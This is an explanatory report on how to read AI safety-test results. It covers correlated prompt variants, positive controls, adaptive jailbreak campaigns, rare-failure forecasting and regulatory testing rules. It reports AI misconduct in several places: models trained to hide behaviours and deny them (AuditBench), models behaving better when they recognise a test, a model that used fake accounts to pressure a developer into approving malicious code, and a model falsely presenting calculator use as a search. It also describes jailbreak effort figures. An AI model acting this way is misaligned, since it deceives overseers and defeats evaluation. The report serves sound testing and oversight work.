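The pharmacy's tester writes 50 seed requests and sends 64 variants of each, for a total of 3,200 tests. The chatbot refuses every request. If the tests were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.09%.

They aren't independent, because variants of one seed ask for the same thing. A chatbot that firmly refuses to forge a prescription for a strong painkiller will probably refuse most rewordings of that request, so the 64th refusal adds less information than the first. The correlation within a seed, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if the variants behave like unrelated requests and 1 if they always pass or fail together. Survey statisticians correct for it by dividing the number of tests by the design effect, where m is the number of variants per seed:

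1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 64 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 7.3, so the 3,200 tests are equivalent to about 438 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.09% to about 0.7%. If ρ were 1, they would be equivalent to 50 independent tests, and the limit would be about 6%.

This is a first-order approximation, because the design effect describes how correlation widens the spread of an average, not how it changes the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each seed has its own failure rate and those rates vary around an overall average. With the same correlation of 0.1, the pharmacy's limit under that model is about 0.3%. The limits from the two corrections differ by a factor of two, but both are well above 0.09%.

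They also imply that the next 3,200 tests would be better used on new seeds. In the beta-binomial model, another 64 variants of each existing seed would lower the limit from 0.31% to 0.24%, while 50 new seeds with 64 variants each would lower it to 0.16%.

If no test fails, the tester can't estimate ρ from the results, because every test had the same outcome. The tester has to take the value from another source, such as tests of an earlier version of the chatbot that did fail, and should name that source in the report.

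Repeated tries raise the same problem. Kaur discusses Anthropic's 2023 report on its model Claude 2, which gave five responses to each of 328 prompts. For four prompts, the model produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce one. But users receive individual responses, and the report didn't include the number of harmful ones among all 1,640. For one of the four prompts, about half of the responses were bad, so the five tries were clearly related.

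### Positive controls

A clean result is also weak evidence unless the test could have found failures. The tester can check this by running the same tests on a positive control, a model known to have the failure, such as a copy of the chatbot with a planted fault. If the full set of tests misses the fault in that copy, a clean result on the real chatbot is no reassurance.

Kaur writes q₁ for the chance that a procedure finds a failure in an unsafe model and q₀ for the chance that it finds one in an acceptable model. After n independent clean runs, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

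[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

A high attack success rate alone doesn't make a test informative. If a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one clean run divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. With a fixed list of prompts, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean tests for a failure rate of 0.1%. But if the procedure succeeds against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, a clean run divides the odds by only 1.5. These success rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements.

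Real detection rates can be low. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and trained them not to admit it. An AI agent questioned each model and listed ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs, and the best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. If an auditor with a 35.5% detection rate and no false alarms found nothing, the odds of a hidden behaviour would fall by only about a third.

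A tester who uses an easy control will overestimate how well the procedure works on a harder target. The best tool in *AuditBench* succeeded in 87% of runs on the easiest group of models, but its advantage largely disappeared on a group that had learned from demonstrations of the behaviour and had stronger training against confessing. The tester will also overestimate the procedure if the target recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

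A control tests the judge as well as the prompts. If the judge catches only a share t of real failures, the rule of three's upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(nt), where n is the number of independent tests. If the judge misses half of the failures, 3,200 independent tests with no detected failures would give a limit of 0.19% instead of 0.09%.

### One adaptive campaign is one trial

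After each refusal, a red-team member usually chooses the next prompt based on what they have just learned. If a campaign of 100 prompts finds nothing, putting n = 100 into the formula does not justify reporting a limit of 3%, because the prompts all depend on one person's ideas and on the chatbot's earlier answers. If that person started from a mistaken guess, all 100 may have missed for the same reason.

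Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person, or a different random starting point for an automated attacker, and using nothing from the first. Suppose 20 such campaigns of 100 prompts each all fail. Treating the 2,000 prompts as independent would give an upper limit of 0.15% on the failure rate per prompt. Counting campaigns instead gives an upper limit of 14% on the chance that another similar campaign would succeed. After a single failed campaign, that limit is 95%, which rules out almost nothing.

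Adaptive campaigns can still be good evidence, since a skilled attacker may have a far higher q₁ than any list of prompts. But testers have to establish the strength of that evidence by measuring the attacker's success rate against a positive control, not by counting the messages sent.

### Certifying a failure rate over a distribution of prompts

A tester can make a stronger claim by defining exactly where the prompts come from. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, do this for social bias. They take sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention and add a random opening text to each set. The text comes from one of three declared sources: random strings, mixtures of known attack texts, or slightly altered internal representations of such texts. They draw sets independently, have a program check the responses for bias, and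 calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval. The resulting certificate puts bounds on the chance that a new set from the same source will produce a biased result.

Some of the same researchers extended the method in two later papers. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) certifies whole conversations. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for defining sources of prompts and drawing independent samples from them. *BEAVER* (2025) calculates firm limits on how likely a model is to give a harmful response to each sampled prompt, so only the choice of prompts is random.

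| Work | What the certificate covers | One result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Conversations built by a declared rule from a network of related harmful questions | For the worst model, at least a 70% chance of a catastrophic response |
| Chaudhary and colleagues, *Lumos* | Prompts generated by a program the tester writes | At least a 24% chance that a small Qwen model reveals private email information |
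| *BEAVER* | A declared mixture of attack prompts and contexts | For each of five models, at least 42% of prompts carry more than a 10% risk of revealing a leaked address |

All three results are lower limits on the failure rate that show a model is unsafe. For a model with no failures, the certificate is the upper limit from the start of this section. Certification specifies which prompts the 0.09% refers to, but it doesn't make 3,200 clean tests stronger evidence.

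The limit applies to the failure rate averaged over the declared source, as Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge. A certificate that the pharmacy's failure rate is below 0.09% could therefore be correct even if one rare prompt always made the chatbot help with forgery.

A certificate can cover an attacker who adapts if the attacker follows a fixed rule. In one of the sources Wang and colleagues use, the next question tends to move closer to the harmful goal after an answer and further from it after a refusal. Each conversation counts as one draw, however many questions it contains. The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who follows a different rule.

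Nazeri and colleagues work with the narrowest distribution, a model's possible responses to one fixed prompt. Their program searches for likely harmful responses and adds up the probabilities the model assigns to them. If the judge classifies those responses correctly, the sum is guaranteed not to exceed the true chance of harm. It can show that a prompt is dangerous even when ordinary sampling finds no failures, but it can't show that a prompt is safe.

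### Forecasting rare failures in deployment

A released chatbot may receive millions of times as many requests as its testers sent. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures at that scale by estimating the probability that each request produces the harmful behaviour. This probability may be above zero even if every response so far has been a refusal. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases.

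Suppose the riskiest 1% of the pharmacy's requests each have at least a 1 in 10⁴ chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest 0.1% at least a 1 in 10³ chance. The exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes it falls by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The exponent would then be 2.25 for 10,000 requests and about 1.69 for 100,000, so the riskiest of 100,000 requests should have about a 2% chance of causing a failure. In general, if p is a request's failure probability, the method uses the ten riskiest requests in the test to fit a straight line relating −ln(−ln p) to the logarithm of the number of requests.

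Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be. For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful response. The models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

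The forecasts cover a larger number of requests from the same source as the test. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt. The forecasts also lack a confidence guarantee like that of a Clopper–Pearson interval.

Measuring such small probabilities by repetition takes a lot of computing. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times to each of five open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests on a single try, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries.

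To get similar estimates from 10 to 20 times fewer samples, researchers altered each model's internal state to make harmful responses more common, then corrected for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful response, that response counts as one thousandth of a failure. The method needs access to the model's weights, so an outside tester can't use it on a closed model.

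Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability for the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. They then used 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to forecast the worst case among unseen ones, and the forecasts were close. But they split the rewordings at random, and each original request had 25, so almost every request probably had rewordings in both parts. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests, but not for new kinds of request.

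OpenAI has tested forecasts of how often a new model will misbehave against the rates in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had an unreleased model write the next response. They used the share of bad responses as the forecast. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

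The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while falsely presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they were more accurate for most of the rates that changed substantially. Williams and colleagues attribute the largest errors mainly to differences between the simulation and the real system, such as how the tools behaved, and less to changes in what users asked.

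These forecasts cover conversations like those in the sample, which left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. An outside tester can use public conversations instead, though with larger errors. Even a perfect simulation can miss rare failures if it is too small. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million would have about a 90% chance of missing it, and by the rule of three, finding no failures would still be consistent with up to 30 in the next ten million.

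## Attackers who adapt and models trained on the tests

The limits and forecasts in the last section apply to requests drawn at random from a fixed source, such as a list of variants or a sample of past conversations. Attackers instead look for a request that works, changing their approach after each refusal and stopping once they succeed.

### Average and worst cases

Let p(v) be the chance that the pharmacy's chatbot helps with a forgery when it receives variant v, and let w(v) be the share of requests that take that form. The average failure rate is Σ w(v)p(v), and the worst case is the largest value of p(v). A test is adequate for the average case if it estimates the sum well, and for the worst case if it would reveal any variant with an unacceptably high p(v).

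Fixed tests generally understate what attackers who adapt can achieve. In the earlier example, one of the 1,024 variants always works and the others never do. Someone who tries variants in random order needs about 512 tries on average to find the one that works, but ten refusals would be enough if each let them rule out half of the remaining variants. Real refusals rarely reveal that much, but the average failure rate is just under 0.1% either way, so it doesn't show how quickly someone could find the weakness.

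A common objection is that coverage provides no evidence of security, because a coverage figure describes only the variants the tester listed, while an attacker can use any variant and needs only one to succeed. Whether that conclusion follows depends on which security claim the tester is making.

A single working variant disproves the claim that no variant works. The pharmacy's chatbot could pass every test on the full list and still help everyone who makes a harmful request in French.

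The claim that no listed variant works can hold even if attackers use variants that aren't on the list. Testers can support it by running each variant enough times and using a reliable judge. The claim is worth making if the list includes the attacks that anyone can copy from the internet, since many people who misuse a chatbot won't invent their own.

The objection also doesn't defeat the claim that finding a working variant takes at least a certain amount of effort, because that claim is consistent with the possibility that one may exist. Coverage gives the claim some indirect support, because attackers have to look further once the developer has blocked the easy variants. But the effort required depends on the easiest variant that still works. If the developer blocks 1,023 easy variants and misses one that is just as easy, an attacker who knows where to look needs no more effort than before.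 To estimate the effort required, someone has to try to break the safeguards and record how much it takes.

### What hours of failed attacks show

Developers and testers often report this effort in hours, as in "experts found no general bypass in 300 hours". A general bypass, usually called a universal jailbreak, is a technique that works across a whole subject. In 2025, Anthropic defined the most worrying kind as one that gets detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a domain. A system can therefore answer several harmful questions during a test even if no one finds a general bypass.

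Successful and failed attacks support different conclusions. If experts break a system in six hours, people with the same skills and access can do it in about six hours. If they fail for 300 hours, the likely cost is higher, but it's unclear by how much. Suppose similar experts would need M hours on average and their chance of success is the same in every hour. The chance of finding nothing in T hours is then

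e^(−T/M)

For T = 300, this is below 5% if M is less than about 100. The result is therefore good evidence against an average of 50 hours but not against an average of 150. Even this conclusion is optimistic, because experts who have run out of ideas gain little from another hour, and automated attackers can also get stuck on one trick.

The number of attackers also matters. If only 1% of 30-hour attempts succeed and 500 people each make one independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). If someone who succeeds publishes the technique, everyone else can use it with almost no effort.

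Published figures show that some systems have become harder to break. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, which is probably the same comparison. AISI still found weaknesses in every system it had tested.

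The hours needed depend heavily on the target. Davies reports about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with public weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, since capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A developer therefore can't use one figure for a whole product or assume a more capable successor will be at least as secure.

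The most recent AISI figure in hours seems to be from May 2026. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. This doesn't mean safeguards weakened after the 7-hour result, because the models differed and the subjects may have too.

Two results from July 2026 are harder to reconcile. On July 10, *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that AISI had found general bypasses of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On July 29, the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimates what it would cost an attacker to break a model reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI's testers broke Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each, but did not break GPT-5.6 Sol or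 Claude Fable 5 under their test conditions. This doesn't rule out someone else having broken them. OpenAI may have repaired the weaknesses in between, or AISI's team may have had more skill, time or access.

Better tools can also make an old figure obsolete. For its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 1, 2026), AISI built a company network with no deliberate way in. The design had passed a security review, but both models broke in. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and breaking into a network is different from getting past a refusal. Still, the result shows why a claim that experts found no way in needs to state when they tested and which tools they used.

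Independent figures also require the developer's cooperation, or at least a product that outsiders can test. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. If developers choose which models AISI tests, a series of its figures may not represent all models.

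Developers do not seem to have published comparable figures in hours during 2026. When Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available again, it proposed a scale for the severity of cyber bypasses instead. The scale rates four things:

- how much the bypass adds to what attackers can already do
- how many different tasks it works on
- how much effort and skill at using language models it takes to turn the bypass into a working attack
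- how easily an attacker could discover or obtain it

This is more informative than a single number of hours, which doesn't show whether the testers were experts in hacking, in prompting models or in both. The ratings also depend on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a bypass that lets a model find the software flaw Log4Shell. The bypass would have been severe in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. The scale is an early draft and doesn't specify how much effort a system must withstand before release.

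### When developers train on the test

Developers can train their models on a published list of variants. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot fails on 10% of the listed variants, and the developer then trains it on all of them. The failure rate on the list falls to 0.1%, but on newly written variants it falls only from 10% to 8%. Coverage was 100% both times, and anyone who sees only the results from the list will think the chatbot has become 100 times as safe.

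Once a developer has trained a model to refuse the inputs on a test list, the list is no longer useful as a sample. Before the training, a formal Swahili email on the list was a reasonable stand-in for others like it. Afterwards, the model may refuse that email but not the others, which weakens the assumption that inputs in one cell pass or fail together.

Training on known attacks is still sensible. Anthropic said in 2025 that it could fix weaknesses quickly by generating artificial attacks similar to those it had discovered and training a new filter on them. This protects users from the discovered attacks and perhaps from related ones. To find out whether the protection extends further, a tester needs attacks that the developer hasn't used. Maiorano's simulated server, for example, blocked every attack in a fixed test but only 6 of 60 others.

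Kaur distinguishes between refusing particular wordings and avoiding the harm whatever form the request takes. Kaur recommends that developers report success rates for held-out families of attacks, meaning whole types of transformation that they did not train on. For a chatbot trained on 20 languages, a new translation into one of them mainly tests whether it memorised particular texts. Translation into a 21st language is a somewhat harder test, and a type of transformation unrelated to language is a better test of wider robustness.

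Kaur doesn't measure the gap between known and held-out families. A precise estimate would be difficult because precision depends more on the number of families tested than on the number of prompts. Suppose a tester holds out five families and the chatbot resists all of them. Even if the five were a random sample of all families, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of families that still work would be 45% (1 − 0.05^(1/5)). Sending thousands of prompts from each family wouldn't lower that limit.

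| Remedy | What it helps with | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the variants secret | Stops developers from training on the exact texts | Outsiders can't check the test, and developers can't repair failures they don't know about |
| Hold out whole families | Shows whether protection extends to unfamiliar attacks | Developers can't use those families in training, and there may be too few for a firm conclusion |
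| Renew the tests regularly | Replaces variants that have leaked or become outdated | Someone has to write and check new ones, and scores are harder to compare over time |

Government testers already rely on secrecy. According to techUK (2024), a British technology trade association, AISI decided not to publish its methods or detailed results because people might use them to manipulate the tests. But secrecy is hard to maintain, because a tester who sends secret variants to a company's service may leave copies in its logs. Even a list of scores reveals information about the test if the developer can adjust the model and repeat the test many times. Kaur suggests that independent bodies maintain the held-out material and control access to it.

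Holding out a family of transformations can also conflict with safety. If the test reveals a serious weakness, the tester should tell the developer, who will then train on it, so the family is no longer held out. The tester needs replacement families ready and should expect to use them up.

Renewing a test set makes results harder to compare over time. Testers can partly solve this by running the old and new sets on the same model. If it fails on 2% of the old set and 6% of the new one, the difference comes from harder variants, training on the old set, or both, not from a change in the model. Comparing only last year's 2% with this year's 6% would wrongly suggest that the model had become less safe.

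### Models that recognise a test

Secret and held-out variants do not help if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. The tester can then cover every cell without learning how the model responds to the same requests from customers.

How much this weakens the evidence depends on how the model recognises tests. Suppose an unsafe model has a 90% chance of recognising each test request, independently of the others, and refuses whenever it does. Then 3,000 tests with no failures provide only about as much evidence as 300 tests the model can't recognise. Running ten times as many tests can make up for this.

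More tests can't solve the problem if the model recognises the evaluation as a whole. Let r be the chance that it does so and then refuses everything, and let p be its failure rate otherwise. Its chance of passing n independent tests is

r + (1 − r)(1 − p)ⁿ

As n grows, this approaches r instead of zero. If r is 30%, someone who starts out thinking this model and one that never fails are equally likely must still give the unsafe one at least a 23% probability, however many clean tests they see. Kaur makes the more general point that if a model adopts one strategy for the whole evaluation, all the tests combined can't provide more information about its safety than knowing the strategy would.

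There is some direct evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In 2026, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that Claude Opus 4.6 uses to represent being under evaluation. In automated audits, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, especially cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, while results on other evaluations changed little. Altering a model's internal state can have side effects, so recognition may not explain the whole increase. The result suggests that ordinary tests made this model look slightly safer than it was.

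A later case shows that an improvement can be hard to interpret when a model may recognize the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an AISI evaluation in which the model tried to get malicious code approved by using fake accounts to pressure a real developer. Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was more aggressive than the other models tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the newer models did so because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. The evaluation concerned an agent's own conduct, not its response to a harmful request, but a test of refusals could face the same ambiguity.

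Repeating the same test on more variants wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both explanations predict good results. Testers would have to change how recognisable the test is while keeping the task the same. They could suppress the internal signals, as Anthropic did, or use material closer to real use, such as the past conversations that OpenAI replayed to forecast misbehaviour.

### Anthropic's release pause

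Despite these problems, developers have to decide when safeguards are good enough. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

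That passage doesn't give a measure of sufficient improvement, such as a detection rate or a number of expert hours. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as making safety and security measures keep up with development, which isn't a measurable threshold either. Anthropic may have an internal target, but outsiders can't use the announcement to judge when the filters have improved enough.

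A developer could meet a target detection rate just by blocking more requests. Anthropic's filters already block some harmless requests to reduce the chance of missing harmful ones, and the company made this "safety margin" larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. A useful standard would therefore limit both the share of held-out attacks that get through and the share of legitimate requests that the filters block. It would also state how much effort a general bypass must take, for whom and with which tools. Anthropic could publish these thresholds without the test requests, so developers would have nothing new to train on.

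## What existing rules accept as evidence of testing

Anthropic was free to pause its releases without publishing the standard its filters must meet. Companies that make software for aircraft or medical devices have less freedom, because their regulators specify what evidence of testing they must supply. AI regulators have begun to do the same, but most of their rules let the company decide how much to test.

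### Aircraft software

DO-178C is an industry standard for aircraft software. RTCA, a US standards organisation, published it in 2011, and aviation regulators in the US and Europe accept it as one way to show that software is fit to fly. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have, from A (a crash) to E (no effect on safety). Level C software needs full statement coverage. Level B adds full branch coverage, and level A adds the stricter modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Levels D and E have no code coverage requirement.

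MC/DC matters for decisions that combine several conditions. The tests have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose an ice warning comes on when the system is switched on and either the left or the right sensor detects ice. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | System on? | Left sensor detects ice? | Right sensor detects ice? | Warning |
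|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | On |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Off |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Off |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | On |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the system is on, and the warning changes. The warning also changes between tests 1 and 3, which differ only in the left sensor, and between tests 3 and 4, which differ only in the right. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 such tests, so ten conditions can take as few as 11 tests instead of all 1,024 combinations. Unlike building a covering array, choosing these tests requires knowing how the program combines its inputs. The four tests don't even cover every pair of input values, since none has the system off and the left sensor clear.

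Developers have to write the tests from the software's requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests cover. If some code remains uncovered, they have to find out why and act on the reason:

- If the tests missed part of a requirement, the developers add the missing tests.
- If the code does something necessary that no requirement mentions, they correct the requirements and test against them.
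- If the code serves no purpose, they remove it.
- If the code is for an option that this aircraft doesn't use, they show that it can't run by accident.

A developer therefore can't close a gap just by writing a test that happens to run the code.

Full coverage is only one of 71 objectives for level A software. It shows that the tests exercised the program's logic, but it doesn't prove that the program is correct. Suppose the warning was meant to come on when the two sensors disagree, and the programmer wrote "either" by mistake. All four tests would still pass, because the mistake would show only when the system is on and both sensors detect ice. Tests written from the correct requirement ought to include that case, which is a good reason not to rely on coverage alone.

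Under DO-178C, developers can't substitute an estimated failure rate for this evidence. Regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that through testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, by the rule of three. The standard relies instead on how developers specified, wrote and checked the software. AI developers can't copy this approach directly, because they don't write a decision into a language model for each kind of request, so tests have no such decisions to cover.

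### Medical devices

*Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers what manufacturers should submit about cybersecurity before they sell a device. The FDA finalised it in 2023 and has revised it since. It says manufacturers should provide details and evidence of several kinds of vulnerability testing, including tests of misuse, tests with malformed and unexpected inputs, and fuzz testing. For an infusion pump that receives instructions over a hospital network, a malformed input might be a message with a missing dose or one far longer than the pump is designed to receive.

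The guidance names fuzzing but sets no minimum number of inputs, hours or level of coverage, so a manufacturer could truthfully report fuzz testing whether it ran a fuzzer for ten minutes or ten weeks. FDA reviewers have to judge whether the work was enough for the device. They get more help with penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, because reports on those should state how independent and expert the testers were, what they tested, for how long, by what methods, and what they found. A reader needs much the same details to interpret a claim that experts failed to break a chatbot.

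Manufacturers should also assess every finding and explain any decision not to fix a problem or to leave it for a later version. If an outside company did the testing, the manufacturer should submit that company's original report, not just a summary.

The guidance is not binding, but US law requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to have processes that provide "reasonable assurance" of cybersecurity, and following the guidance is a practical way to show this. A fuzzing report with no crashes is part of the evidence, but it doesn't establish how likely the next input is to cause a crash. The FDA doesn't ask manufacturers for the kind of residual risk estimate that Böhme developed.

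### Europe's duty to test models under attack

AI rules differ in what they require testers to vary, how much testing they demand and who decides when it is enough. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. Their developers must evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, including conducting and documenting adversarial testing. Under *Recital 114*, developers can use their own staff or independent outsiders, as appropriate. Neither passage specifies which transformations to test or how many tests to run.

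This duty falls on the model's developer, so the pharmacy wouldn't normally have it, even if its chatbot ran on such a model. The pharmacy would have to tell customers they were talking to an AI system, but the model could go through extensive adversarial testing without anyone checking whether the pharmacy's version helps with forged prescriptions.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can choose to sign, gives more detail. Its instructions on what to vary are more about the effort behind an attack than the form of a request. Testers must use techniques at least as good as those available to the people likely to misuse the model. Suggested techniques include prompt engineering and further training of the model. Testers must also give the model the tools it is expected to have in real use, and include open-ended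 testing for unexpected behaviour. The Code doesn't specify languages, writing styles or combinations of features.

Signatories have to test their safeguards, including under attack, "at a breadth and depth appropriate" to how much the case for release relies on them. Suppose one developer argues that its model knows too little to help with a biological weapon, while another argues that filters will stop a more knowledgeable model from helping. The second developer needs to test its safeguards far more thoroughly, because its argument fails if attackers can get past the filters. The principle is sensible, but reasonable people could disagree widely about how many variants it requires.

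The few numbers in the Code concern resources and reporting. It gives 20 working days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. The developer's report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five help show what a test looked like, but if 1% of the responses were harmful, there would be a 95% chance that none of the five would be harmful. The AI Office can ask for a larger random sample, which would let it check the judge as well as the prompts.

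Developers decide what level of risk is acceptable, but they must define measurable levels of risk for the main dangers and leave a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities and for safeguards that attackers might get around. Developers must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for accepting the risk would no longer hold. For a test of refusals, one such condition might be the discovery of a new family of attacks.

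Independent outside evaluators normally have to test the model too. A developer can skip this if it looks for qualified evaluators early and can't find any, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different danger and know of no difference between the models, including in their safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

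The idea behind this exemption is that a less capable model can do less harm. That is often right, but Davies found that capability scores are a poor guide to whether safeguards work. A new model could have equal scores and still have an undiscovered weakness in its refusals, which the condition about known differences wouldn't reveal.

Other provisions help preserve the value of tests. Developers must give some independent evaluators free access to their released models, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 working days. They also can't train on the inputs or outputs of those evaluators' tests without permission, which addresses developers improving their scores by learning the test, at least when outsiders run it.

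In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Code still lets developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. In one of her examples, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities and counted refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the tasks it refused. This is a cautious way to measure a dangerous capability. In a test of safeguards, a refusal would also be a success, but for a different reason, so readers need to know whether a test was meant to measure capabilities or safeguards.

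Her criticism is strongest on how much testing is enough, because the Code calls for a justification without saying what would make one adequate. As she acknowledges, the Code does require reasons for some of the most important choices. She also describes signing the Code as a way to gain a presumption of compliance with the Act, but the Code itself says that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

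### What the Commission can check for itself

The European Commission doesn't have to rely on developers' reports. Its AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office and can alert it to possible systemic risks.

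Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the EU's AI Office evaluate a model when the developer's information isn't enough to establish compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult a board of representatives from the EU's member countries, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing. The article doesn't require the Office to test every model before release.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) sets out how much access the Commission can demand, which can include the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. With the weights, evaluators could calculate measures that an outside tester usually can't, such as coverage of the model's internal states or Angell and colleagues' estimates of rare failures. The regulation entered into force on 10 August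 2026, according to the Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests. This lets evaluators use secret variants without leaving copies for the developer to train on. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to consider any contracts they have had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months.

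If the Commission finds a problem, it can require a developer to correct it or reduce the risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the US law firm Wilson Sonsini. In urgent cases, the Commission can order temporary measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the rules and that there is a risk of serious damage.

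These powers make the EU's flexible standard more demanding than its wording suggests. A developer that tests only English requests can call its testing appropriate, but the AI Office could run its own tests in Swahili and challenge the claim. It is uncertain how often the office will do this, because the powers are only four months old.

### China's question counts and pass rates

China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, contains the numbers that the European rules lack. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It is meant mainly for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports the process companies use to register these services with the authorities. "GB/T" means that it is a recommended national standard, not a mandatory one.

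The standard lists 31 types of risk. The first 17 are eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting people to subvert the state or promoting violence, and nine kinds of discrimination. The other 14 include disclosing trade secrets, invading privacy and giving inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. A company builds three banks of test questions and draws random samples from them.

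| What the questions test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum per type | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are safe | 2,000 | 50 for each of the first 17 risks, 20 for each of the other 14 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% safe on both checks |
| Whether the model refuses when it should | 500 | 20 for each of the first 17 risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
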